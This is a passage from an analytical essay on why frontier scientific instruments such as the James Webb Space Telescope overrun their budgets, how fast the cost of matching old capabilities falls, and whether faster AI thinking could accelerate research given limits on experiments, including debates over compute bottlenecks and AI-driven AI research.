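| New baseline, 2018 | $9.66 billion | March 2021 | 0% |

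The first figure comes from Science News' *Star Cents* and the second from *NASA's Space Telescope Cost Overruns May Imperil Other Projects*. Both date from before NASA had a finished design. The usual figure of 95 per cent is measured from 2009, when the agency formally committed to a budget. Russell (2021), a director at GAO, gives it in congressional testimony, *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes*. These sums are not adjusted for inflation, so some of the increase is due to rising prices during a delay of seven and a half years.

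In its *Final Report*, the JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010), which NASA set up at a senator's request, blamed the James Webb Space Telescope's overrun on budgeting and management and praised the engineering. NASA's leaders had believed that the telescope had a 70 per cent chance of launching by June 2014 for nearly $5 billion, but the panel concluded that it had had none. The project team had not costed the remaining work item by item and had left known problems out of its budget. The NASA centre in charge required a 25 per cent reserve each year, but the 2009 budget had only 17 per cent. Technical difficulty mattered more before NASA set the project's baseline, because several new technologies took longer and cost more than NASA had forecast between 2002 and 2008.

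When money ran short, managers postponed work to the next year, which typically made it cost two to three times as much because other tasks depended on it. In 2008 the team postponed $50–70 million of work. At that rate, the work would cost $100–210 million, more than the entire $63 million reserve for 2009, so the team had to postpone more.

The panel thought $6.5 billion would be enough if NASA found about $250 million extra in each of the next two years. Otherwise, it warned, the launch would slip and the cost would probably grow by more than the shortfall. NASA's 2011 plan moved the launch to October 2018 and raised the total to $8.84 billion. Russell reports that the agency had to find $1.4 billion to cover the increase and took about half of it from its science divisions.

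The next problems came during assembly and testing. NASA (2018) published the findings of a second review board, which described three mistakes by workers at the main contractor, Northrop Grumman:

- They cleaned valves in the propulsion system with an unsuitable solvent, because nobody had checked with the manufacturer. The valves had to come out for repair or replacement.
- A technician miswired a test and sent too much voltage through some sensors. The inspector had taken the technician's word that the wiring was right.
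- Workers tightened the nuts on the sunshield's covers only until they were flush with their bolts, so that the bolts would not snag the shield. The nuts then didn't lock, and after a noise test engineers found loose parts inside the spacecraft.

The board's chair, Tom Young, estimated that avoidable errors had added about a year and a half and $600 million to the project, according to Spaceflight Now's *Webb’s launch delayed to 2021 at an extra cost of nearly $1 billion*. That sum is nearly three-quarters of the $828 million that NASA added to the budget in 2018. Further test problems, the pandemic and trouble with the European launch rocket then delayed the launch by another nine months.

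Even so, Webb was fairly cheap for its size. *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* compares Webb's $10 billion cost with about $9 billion, after inflation, for Hubble, whose mirror is only 2.4 metres wide. The old cost curve for space telescopes predicted that Webb would cost seven times as much as Hubble. This suggests part of Webb's overrun came from estimates that were never realistic.

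### Five other projects

The table lists early and later cost estimates for five other projects. The estimates are not strictly comparable. For example, FAIR's first figure is in 2005 prices, and DUNE's figures cover only the American share.

| Project | Early estimate | Later estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE, a neutrino experiment in the United States | about $1.5 billion (2015) | about $3.3 billion (2023) | Under construction |
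| FAIR, a particle accelerator in Germany | about €1 billion (2010) | over €3 billion | Under construction |
| Square Kilometre Array, radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa | €0.65 billion (2013) | €1.3 billion (2021) | Under construction |
| Mars Sample Return | about $4 billion (2020) | $11 billion, then $7 billion | Cancelled |
| SPHEREx, a small space telescope | $451 million (2021) | about $488 million | Launched in March 2025 |

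Mars Sample Return was meant to bring back rocks that a NASA rover is collecting. A redesign cut the estimated cost from $11 billion to about $7 billion, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China*, but Congress still withdrew the funding. Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, reports that a new NASA team will start looking for a cheaper approach in January. The saving of about $4 billion was only an estimate, but it shows how much the cost of a frontier project can depend on its design.

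SPHEREx, which maps the whole sky in infrared light, launched a month before its target date and about 8 per cent over its baseline cost. It needed only one new technology, and the team proved that technology before the preliminary design review. In 2021 an analysis showed that the telescope's mirrors would break off their mounts. Redesigning the support structure delayed the next review, but engineers had found the fault while the spacecraft was still at the design stage.

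The Roman Space Telescope was close to budget in 2021, when NASA raised its estimate from $3.93 billion to $4.32 billion and blamed the pandemic for the whole increase. It helped that another federal agency had already had Roman's 2.4-metre telescope built, and that NASA had reduced the mission's scope before setting the baseline. Reviewers found in 2017 that NASA could not afford the planned mission, so it dropped part of one instrument.

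NASA's overruns are concentrated in a few projects, as in Flyvbjerg's data. GAO's *Assessments of Major Projects* (2021) put the total cost growth of NASA's major projects at $9.6 billion, of which $7.1 billion came from Webb and the Space Launch System rocket.

### Which overruns better planning could prevent

Approving a project before its technology works is risky. GAO recommends that teams test a realistic prototype in space-like conditions before the preliminary design review. Webb's team met this standard for all nine of its critical technologies, but the telescope's price still nearly doubled, so proven technology is not enough to prevent overruns. Roman's team had met it for four out of nine. Simulation can reduce the number of prototypes engineers need, but they still have to test some. The 2010 panel also thought that a good cost estimate for such a project is usually impossible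 until the preliminary design is done. A funder who waits until then to promise a price would avoid some overruns, even if forecasting did not improve.

Better forecasts help only if decision-makers use them. In 2008 NASA had an independent estimate of Webb's development cost that was about $640 million higher than the budget it approved. Using that estimate would have raised the total to about $5.6 billion, still far too low. AI might produce better estimates from the records of past projects, but if Flyvbjerg is right, promoters would have a reason to ignore them.

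Stretched funding, which hurt the budgets of both the Super Collider and Webb, is also largely a political problem. Software could show managers how much a postponement will cost later, but NASA's managers knew the Webb team was postponing work and tacitly accepted it.

AI has more scope to help with late changes and one-off parts. Changing how tightly workers fastened the sunshield's nuts solved one problem and created another. Modelling the fastener under vibration might have revealed the second problem. The 2018 board found that no test bed represented the whole observatory and that the simulators of its parts were not always accurate. An AI system that compared work instructions with manufacturers' manuals might have caught the wrong solvent, and a camera might have caught the bad wiring. One-off machines also give workers little chance to practise. Solar farms install the same panel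 thousands of times, which probably helps explain their small overruns.

Projects with many partners have more ways to go wrong, as ITER has shown. On Webb, the review board got different answers about whether the director of the NASA centre was responsible for the mission's success. Good planning can settle who does what, but it can't make a partner's factory or parliament work faster.

Some evidence from ordinary construction suggests that digital models reduce rework. In 2007 a Stanford University research centre reported on 32 large building projects that had used three-dimensional models to find clashes, such as a pipe that runs through a beam, before anyone built them. The largest saving was 10 per cent of the contract value, and the software was not AI. Webb's designers also list end-to-end modelling among the things that lowered its cost, without saying by how much. Neither the Webb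 reviews nor the GAO reports measure any rework that AI prevented.

### An estimate of execution cost

By a rough estimate, poor execution accounts for between 6 and 49 per cent of Webb's $9.66 billion cost. The lower figure is the $600 million that Young attributed to avoidable errors, and it is a minimum because it leaves out the cost of postponing work. The upper figure is the whole $4.7 billion increase since 2009, which includes work that NASA should have budgeted for from the start.

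The 2010 panel's estimate gives a figure in between. If Webb could have launched for $6.5 billion with enough money and better management, the other $3.2 billion, or 33 per cent, was execution cost. The panel's range of $6.2–6.8 billion gives 30 to 36 per cent. The true share could be lower, because the panel had no time for a detailed estimate and may have missed necessary work. It could also be higher, because the $6.5 billion already included waste from before 2010. A reasonable guess is a third, with a range of 20 to 45 per cent.

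For SPHEREx and Roman, the increase over the baseline is less than 10 per cent of the latest cost figure. For DUNE, FAIR and the Square Kilometre Array, it is between half and two-thirds, but an unknown part of that comes from inflation, changes in scope and early estimates that were guesses. If half of the increase is execution cost, then execution accounts for 25 to 33 per cent of the latest figure.

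These cases suggest that execution cost is about a quarter of the price of a large scientific project, and plausibly anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent. The sample is small and includes several projects that are well known because they went wrong, so the typical share may be lower. If the share is a quarter, perfect execution would cut the price of a $10 billion instrument to $7.5 billion.

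## Does it get cheaper to match an old frontier?

Perfect execution might cut the price of a frontier instrument by a quarter, but waiting often saves much more. Reproduction cost is the price of matching an old frontier. For reading a human genome, it has fallen about 180,000-fold since 2001. For AI models, it falls several-fold a year, even as the best models get more expensive to run. But there is still no cheap way to reach the LHC's collision energy, and few companies can make chips that were state of the art in 2020.

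### Reading a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has recorded what the sequencing centres it funds spend on reading a human-sized genome. The figure covers labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. It excludes quality control and most of the later analysis. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, compare the whole series with what the cost would have been if it had halved every two years, as in Moore's law.

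| Date | Cost per genome | Cost at the pace of Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | $11,907,884 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $2,976,971 |
| July 2015 | $1,363 | $811,602 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $78,229 |

The cost halved about every 14 months on average, but unevenly. Between October 2007 and October 2011 it fell 920-fold, as the centres switched to second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. It then took more than ten years to fall another 15-fold.

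The series stops in 2022, and the only figures since then are sellers' prices. Illumina (2025), which makes sequencing machines, put the price of sequencing a genome at around $200. Its rival Element Biosciences (2026) announced a $689,000 benchtop machine that it says will do it for $100. The machine is due to ship in the second half of 2026.

Element's $100 price is not comparable with NHGRI's figures. According to the *Omics! Omics!* post *Element Previews High-Throughput VITARI* (2026), the machine reads 3 trillion bases (DNA letters) in a 36-hour run, at $1 per billion. Reading a genome 30 times over, the usual standard, takes about 90 billion bases, so the $100 seems to cover little beyond the chemicals. Spread over three years, the machine's purchase price would add about $28 per genome if it ran without a break, and more than $110 if it ran a quarter of the time.

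The low prices are also for sequencing short fragments, which software fits to a reference genome that others have already assembled. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost of a high-quality genome assembled from long fragments at about $20,000.

Genomics is not a clear case of rising frontier costs. Two programmes at the US National Institutes of Health together aim to sequence 300,000 whole genomes, which would cost $300 million at $1,000 each. The usual figure for the Human Genome Project, which produced the first human genome, is $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, although that depends on which pilot projects are counted. The largest projects may well have become cheaper too, but far more slowly than sequencing a single genome.

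### The price of a test score

For AI models, the two prices move in opposite directions. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running models on three standard tests. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, AIME is based on an American school mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens (word fragments) it read and wrote by the lowest price any provider charged between April 2024 and November 2025.

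They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. They counted only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, because a buyer would have no reason to choose the others.

| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

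Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The software data include only 13 prices and are consistent with no fall at all, since a factor below 1 would be a price rise. When the team included every model, the falls for the first two tests were a little over half as large.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored best rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If a test cost $100 to run on the best model one year, matching that score a year later would cost $10 to $20, while running the new best model would cost $300 to $1,800. Both trends can hold because the best models write much more text before they answer. If each token costs a tenth as much but a better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold. These figures exclude the cost of training the models.

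The team also estimated how much each cause contributed to the fall in price. For GPQA-Diamond, better algorithms contributed the most, making a given score about 3.2 times cheaper each year without requiring a new kind of factory. Better hardware made it about 1.4 times cheaper each year, and the remaining factor of about 1.15 probably reflects competition between sellers.

### An accelerator in every large hospital

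Some physical instruments have also gone from the frontier to ordinary use. Hospitals treat cancer with linear accelerators that bring electrons to roughly 6 to 20 million electronvolts and fire them at a metal target, producing X-rays that doctors aim at the tumour. In the early 1940s, 20 million electronvolts was a record for electrons. The International Atomic Energy Agency now lists nearly 8,800 radiotherapy centres and over 16,000 machines that treat patients with an external beam, some of which use radioactive cobalt instead of an accelerator.

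*More than 16,000 more linear accelerators needed to meet global demand* (Iversen, 2025) reports a *Lancet Oncology* study that estimated the cost of new and replacement machines up to 2045 at $123.9 billion. If this bought 16,000 new machines and replaced each of today's 16,000 once, each would cost about $3.9 million, including installation. CERN's next collider would cost almost 5,000 times as much. The machines of the 1940s were not billion-dollar projects either, so this example shows that an old frontier technology became an ordinary purchase, but not that its price collapsed.

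### Wright's law

A common explanation for falling prices is Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. The task force that priced rival colliders used the same rule for magnets. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8:

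cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × 0.8^(number of doublings)

If each doubling of output cuts the unit cost by 20 per cent, the 1,024th unit, which comes after ten doublings, costs about 11 per cent as much as the first (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). A machine built once gets no such saving, and a second copy would cost only 20 per cent less. Each doubling also takes twice as many units as the one before, so the eleventh takes another 1,024 units.

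Parts of a one-off machine can still get cheaper as factories make more of them. The collider estimates already include that saving, so a second machine would not repeat it. But if the second machine had the same number of magnets, its last magnet would cost 20 per cent less than the last one in the first machine.

Wright's law can't explain all the falls in cost. Sequencing became 920 times cheaper in four years. If the cost fell 20 per cent with each doubling of total output, that would take about 31 doublings, or more than a billionfold increase in output. The new method must account for most of that fall.

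It is also hard to tell whether production causes a price to fall. When output grows at a steady rate, a price that falls with each doubling of cumulative output also falls steadily with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that Wright's law and a simple yearly decline then give similar forecasts. If research elsewhere caused the decline, a government that paid for extra production might not make the instrument any cheaper.

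Building many copies does not guarantee that costs will fall, either. The world has built hundreds of nuclear reactors, but in some cases their costs have risen with experience, according to *The structure of technological learning* (2026). *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) finds the strongest learning in simple products that need no adaptation to each site, such as LEDs and solar modules, whose price has fallen by more than 25 per cent per doubling. It predicts that fusion plants will cost more per kilowatt than fission plants because they are more complex. If so, SPARC's success would not by itself make fusion's costs fall as solar power's have.

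### Old frontiers that stay expensive

The LHC first collided protons in 2009, and no one has built a cheaper machine that matches it. Building a match from scratch would still cost about $14 billion by Shiltsev's formula. One reason no one has built a cheaper match is that few people need such high energies, and those who do can share the LHC.

The other reason is that a collider matching the LHC has to be large. At the accelerating gradient Fermilab reached in 2017, an electron needs less than a metre to gain the energy of a hospital beam, but a proton would need about 220 km to reach the 7 TeV of an LHC beam. A ring is shorter, but with today's magnets it still has to be many kilometres around.

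Few companies own advanced chip factories, even though the factories have plenty of customers. TSMC's 5 nm process is six years old, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make comparable chips in large volume. GlobalFoundries, another big contract manufacturer, gave up on leading-edge chips in 2018, when it stopped developing its 7 nm process. Designers can order 5 nm chips, and may pay less per transistor than for newer ones, but a company that wants to make them needs equipment that, by Bajarin's estimate, cost $16 billion for a large plant in 2020.

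Matching an old frontier also takes practical knowledge that engineers gain by running a process and seldom write down. Intel's 10 nm process ran years late even though Intel had more experience than almost anyone. Export controls add to the difficulty by keeping ASML's EUV machines out of China.

The table sets out how these conditions differ.

| Capability | Who buys the instrument | Can it shrink? | Know-how and supply |
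|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a genome | Many laboratories and hospitals | Yes, to a benchtop machine | Several competing sellers |
| A given AI test score | Very many users | Yes, to smaller models | Anyone can run the models that developers publish |
| 20 MeV electron beam | Thousands of hospitals | Yes, to fit in a room | A few established makers |
| LHC collision energy | One laboratory | Not with present magnets | Widely published, but one team has built it |
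| 5 nm chip factory | Three companies | The transistors shrink, the factory doesn't | Mostly inside firms, with export controls |

Faster thinking would affect each of these conditions differently. An AI trained on a chipmaker's records might capture some of its engineers' tacit knowledge, but rivals would not have those records. Export controls are political decisions and could end without any advance in technology. A smaller proton ring would need a better superconductor, which somebody would have to make and test.

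### What AI can do with cheap instruments

Where old instruments are cheap, an AI that designs experiments quickly can run a lot of them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a self-driving laboratory does this in a loop. Software chooses experiments and turns them into instructions, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5's task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a tube using lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria. GPT-5 wrote the recipes, and software checked that the robots could carry them out. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes. The robots mixed the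 recipes in 20-microlitre drops, left them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each drop had made.

In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 in an earlier paper by Olsen and colleagues, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws.

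The 40 per cent saving overstates what GPT-5 contributed. Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from the earlier paper and did not rerun its recipe themselves. Halfway through, staff improved the lysate and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the earlier paper.

A litre of the new mixture cost about $1,280 instead of $1,676, and cheaper reagents explain only about $65 of that difference. The other five-sixths came from using less lysate and DNA, in amounts that the protocol fixed for every reaction. GPT-5's recipes did help the reaction produce more protein from less of both. But when the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see on a standard gel.

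Six rounds of 20-hour reactions, run back to back, would take only five days of the six months. The rest of the time went to preparing materials, running the plates and improving the process, and the last three rounds took only two months. People still wrote the robots' protocols and loaded the supplies.

OpenAI argues that ordinary kits for this work are priced for human-paced research, so the cost of reagents becomes the limit once robots run thousands of reactions. With the new mixture, the ingredients for one 20-microlitre reaction cost about 2.6 cents. At that price, the ingredients for the project's roughly 150,000 measurements would cost about $4,000, excluding plates, robots and staff.

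*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes another system, AutoDNA, which makes, copies and reads DNA and adjusts its procedures to the state of its instruments while several people use them. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that such laboratories show what AI can do with a limited set of equipment, and that their autonomy depends on far more than a language model.

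Work behind the instrument frontier can still produce new knowledge. Between about 2002 and 2005, the International HapMap Project studied DNA from more than 250 people to map common genetic differences. Reading all their genomes might have cost $2.5 billion, so the researchers read selected stretches instead. At Illumina's price, 250 whole genomes would now cost about $50,000. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand write that many of geneticists' later questions arose only once the data existed. They expect the next obstacle to be combining patients' records in ways the patients have agreed to, which cheaper sequencing doesn't solve.

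However, many cheap instruments can't replace a frontier one. The world's 16,000 radiotherapy machines together can't produce one collision at the LHC's energy. A laboratory like Ginkgo's can test thousands of protein recipes with commercial liquid handlers and plate readers, but an engineer testing a change to a 2 nm process needs wafers from a line that can make 2 nm chips.

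## How much could research speed up if only the thinking became faster?

Amdahl's law splits a project into thinking and experiments, and assumes that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. Economists use a more flexible formula for complementary inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which lets one input partly replace the other:

output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

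K is the quantity of experiments and L is the quantity of thinking, both set to 1 for today. Output is the pace of progress relative to today's. The weight a sets how much experiments count, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. When ρ is below 0, they are complements, so a shortage of either one holds back progress.

### The ceiling on progress

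Suppose AI supplies more and more thinking while the number of experiments stays the same, so K remains 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and output approaches a^(1/ρ). If a is 0.5 and ρ is −0.5, this limit is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so even unlimited thinking would make progress at most four times as fast as today.

The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when a is 0.5.

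| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At ρ = −1 the formula becomes 1/(a + (1 − a)/L), which is Amdahl's law with thinking as the part that speeds up. As ρ gets closer to zero, thinking can replace experiments more easily and the ceiling rises quickly, but getting near it can take an enormous amount of thinking. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in thinking reaches only a third of the ceiling.

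The weight matters too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the weight of thinking at 0.7, because about 70 per cent of American research spending goes on labour. With a = 0.3 for everything else, the ceilings are about 410 at ρ = −0.2, 11 at −0.5 and 3.3 at −1. In a field where experiments have a weight of 0.7, they are about 6, 2 and 1.4. (The paper itself sets ρ at 0, which has no ceiling.)

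### Estimating ρ

Economists estimate ρ by watching what firms do when prices change. If wages rise relative to the price of machines and firms respond by buying many more machines per worker, workers and machines are easy to substitute for each other. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought reports in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, the ceiling is then between just under 2 and about 100.

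Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the figure directly for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In this field the instrument is the computing cluster, and an experiment is usually a trial training run. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each firm and year, they compared research computing per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing.

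Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so anything above 1 means ρ is positive. On that estimate, thinking can replace computing easily enough that faster thinking alone could speed up research without limit.

But AI models have also grown. If researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments a firm can afford, and the price of each one rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. Their economic model rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make thinking and large experiments perfect complements, so more thinking without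 more large experiments would add nothing.

Both results come from the same 27 observations, so the data can't settle the matter. The firms' headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the true ratio changed over time, that would affect the result, especially in the second model, though a constant ratio other than a third would not.

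### Does AI research run out of computing power?

AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off rapid progress without new chips. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argue that such a burst would soon stall because finding out what works requires experiments, which take computing power. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last. They cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. That corresponds to ρ of about −0.4, which in the formula with equal weights caps the speed-up at about sixfold.

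Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion of AI researchers would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. Over long periods, economists also find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of, which fast-thinking AI researchers might do in days.

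Davidson's best argument is that the number of experiments isn't fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips for the past decade, so the world can now run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

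A commenter on Davidson's post pushed the objection further. Computing for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since 2012, while the labour devoted to them has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, the extra computing should have stopped helping long ago. Davidson agreed that this counts against the simplest version of the formula, but thought a version based on the number of near-frontier experiments held up better, since that number has changed much less.

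He expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0, where limits on computing would slow research only late in the process. His personal guess is that there is a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software-driven explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing within a year and without more hardware. But by the formula, research at ρ = −0.2 would go only a third as fast as at ρ = 0 once thinking has grown a thousandfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also models the subject, deliberately leaves out limits on experimental computing.

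### Running a million researchers at once

More chips do not solve every problem, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, but two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery.

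Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to build it first.

AI research has the same two constraints. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI copies can share notes and code instantly, so the first automated teams may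 work together far better than people do.

Trammell distinguishes three possibilities. If the tools for dividing and coordinating work improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve even more slowly, growth is faster than today's but does not keep accelerating. Nobody has measured which applies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time, and recording when extra agents start to duplicate work.

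### Whether better thinkers need fewer experiments

Dario Amodei holds a middle position. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive web page based on his essay, lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the time experiments take, missing data, inherently complex systems, people who resist change or have to stay involved, and physical law. Amodei thinks intelligence will get around most of these in time and that AI will build better AI. But he expects this to affect science less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit the pace.

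He argues that biology could advance quickly because a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools or techniques, such as ways of measuring or editing cells, that make many other kinds of work possible. A few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that they depend more on skill than luck. If so, an abundance of skilled AI researchers could produce more of them, and each one would make later experiments quicker or more informative.

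Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that Amodei has repeated his forecast of a tenfold speed-up in biology. With equal weights and a fixed number of experiments, the CES formula allows a tenfold speed-up only if ρ is above about −0.3. At ρ = −0.2, that speed-up takes about 800 times as much thinking. For his forecast to hold, either thinking must replace experiments rather easily or better tools must increase the number of experiments.

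Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect experiments to matter less than that. They concede in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website, that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait, just as a faster car does not shorten the time a shopper spends in the shop.

They argue that a researcher, unlike the shopper, can change which experiments have to be done. A good thinker may realise that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It may run many rough tests at once, or combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards. If it has ten plausible guesses, it may build a device that works whichever one is right. Engineers already adjust in this way. They test software constantly because testing is cheap, but they plan a space probe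 carefully and pack it with instruments because they can launch it only once.

Their main historical example is Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers tested it on new data in 1919, when they measured how the sun's gravity bent starlight during an eclipse. But the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so a careful physicist had good reason to believe it before the eclipse.

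The example depends on Mercury's orbit already being on record, whereas collider physicists still lack the data to choose between their theories. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the final two years. The project shows how much people can gain by working on a bottleneck, but the gain came partly from better equipment, which somebody had to design, build and test.

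Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that more research output means more progress. Their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* notes that the number of published papers has grown exponentially for decades without a matching rise in the rate of discovery. It compares using AI to write more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the jam. This objection applies most strongly when AI produces more findings that people must read and check, and less when AI picks the right experiment and makes nine others unnecessary.

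### Has AI sped up AI research?

If faster thinking can speed up research that depends on costly equipment, the effect should appear first in AI research, where researchers use the best AI tools and the experiments are computations. The field's equipment has also grown very quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. About 90 per cent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of its models.

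Algorithms have also improved. The computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, from 2019, has fallen about 700-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Some of this improvement may depend on larger clusters, because Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme version of that idea, better algorithms add nothing until somebody builds a cluster large enough to use them.

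Companies report large effects from their own AI tools. The figures below are all self-reported, and most measure activity or opinion.

| Who reports it | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Their own estimate of how much more they get done with Claude | about 4-fold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8-fold |
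| Anthropic, April 2026 | How often its newest model made better research decisions than people | 64 per cent, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Share of research computing used by AI coding tools, over six months | 100-fold |
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, May 2026 | Their own estimate of the gain from AI | 1.4- to 2-fold |

Anthropic also says that Claude now leads 26 per cent of its AI research (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens its numbers as the checks take shape*). In an amended prospectus for its share sale, the company says that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its new code and that the resulting acceleration may soon cross a threshold in its safety policy (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*). A company preparing to sell shares has reason to present its product as powerful. People also judge their own productivity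 badly, and a randomised study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed them down.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the gains are large enough for AI progress to keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Each 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage rise in effort yields about the same percentage rise in efficiency. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself if 6.5 extra points of capability raised research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15 per cent per point.

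To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI tools gave almost no benefit with the earlier model and used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for the later one. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is below the threshold. With the gains of 1.4- to 2-fold in METR's survey, the same calculation gives 2 to 4 per cent.

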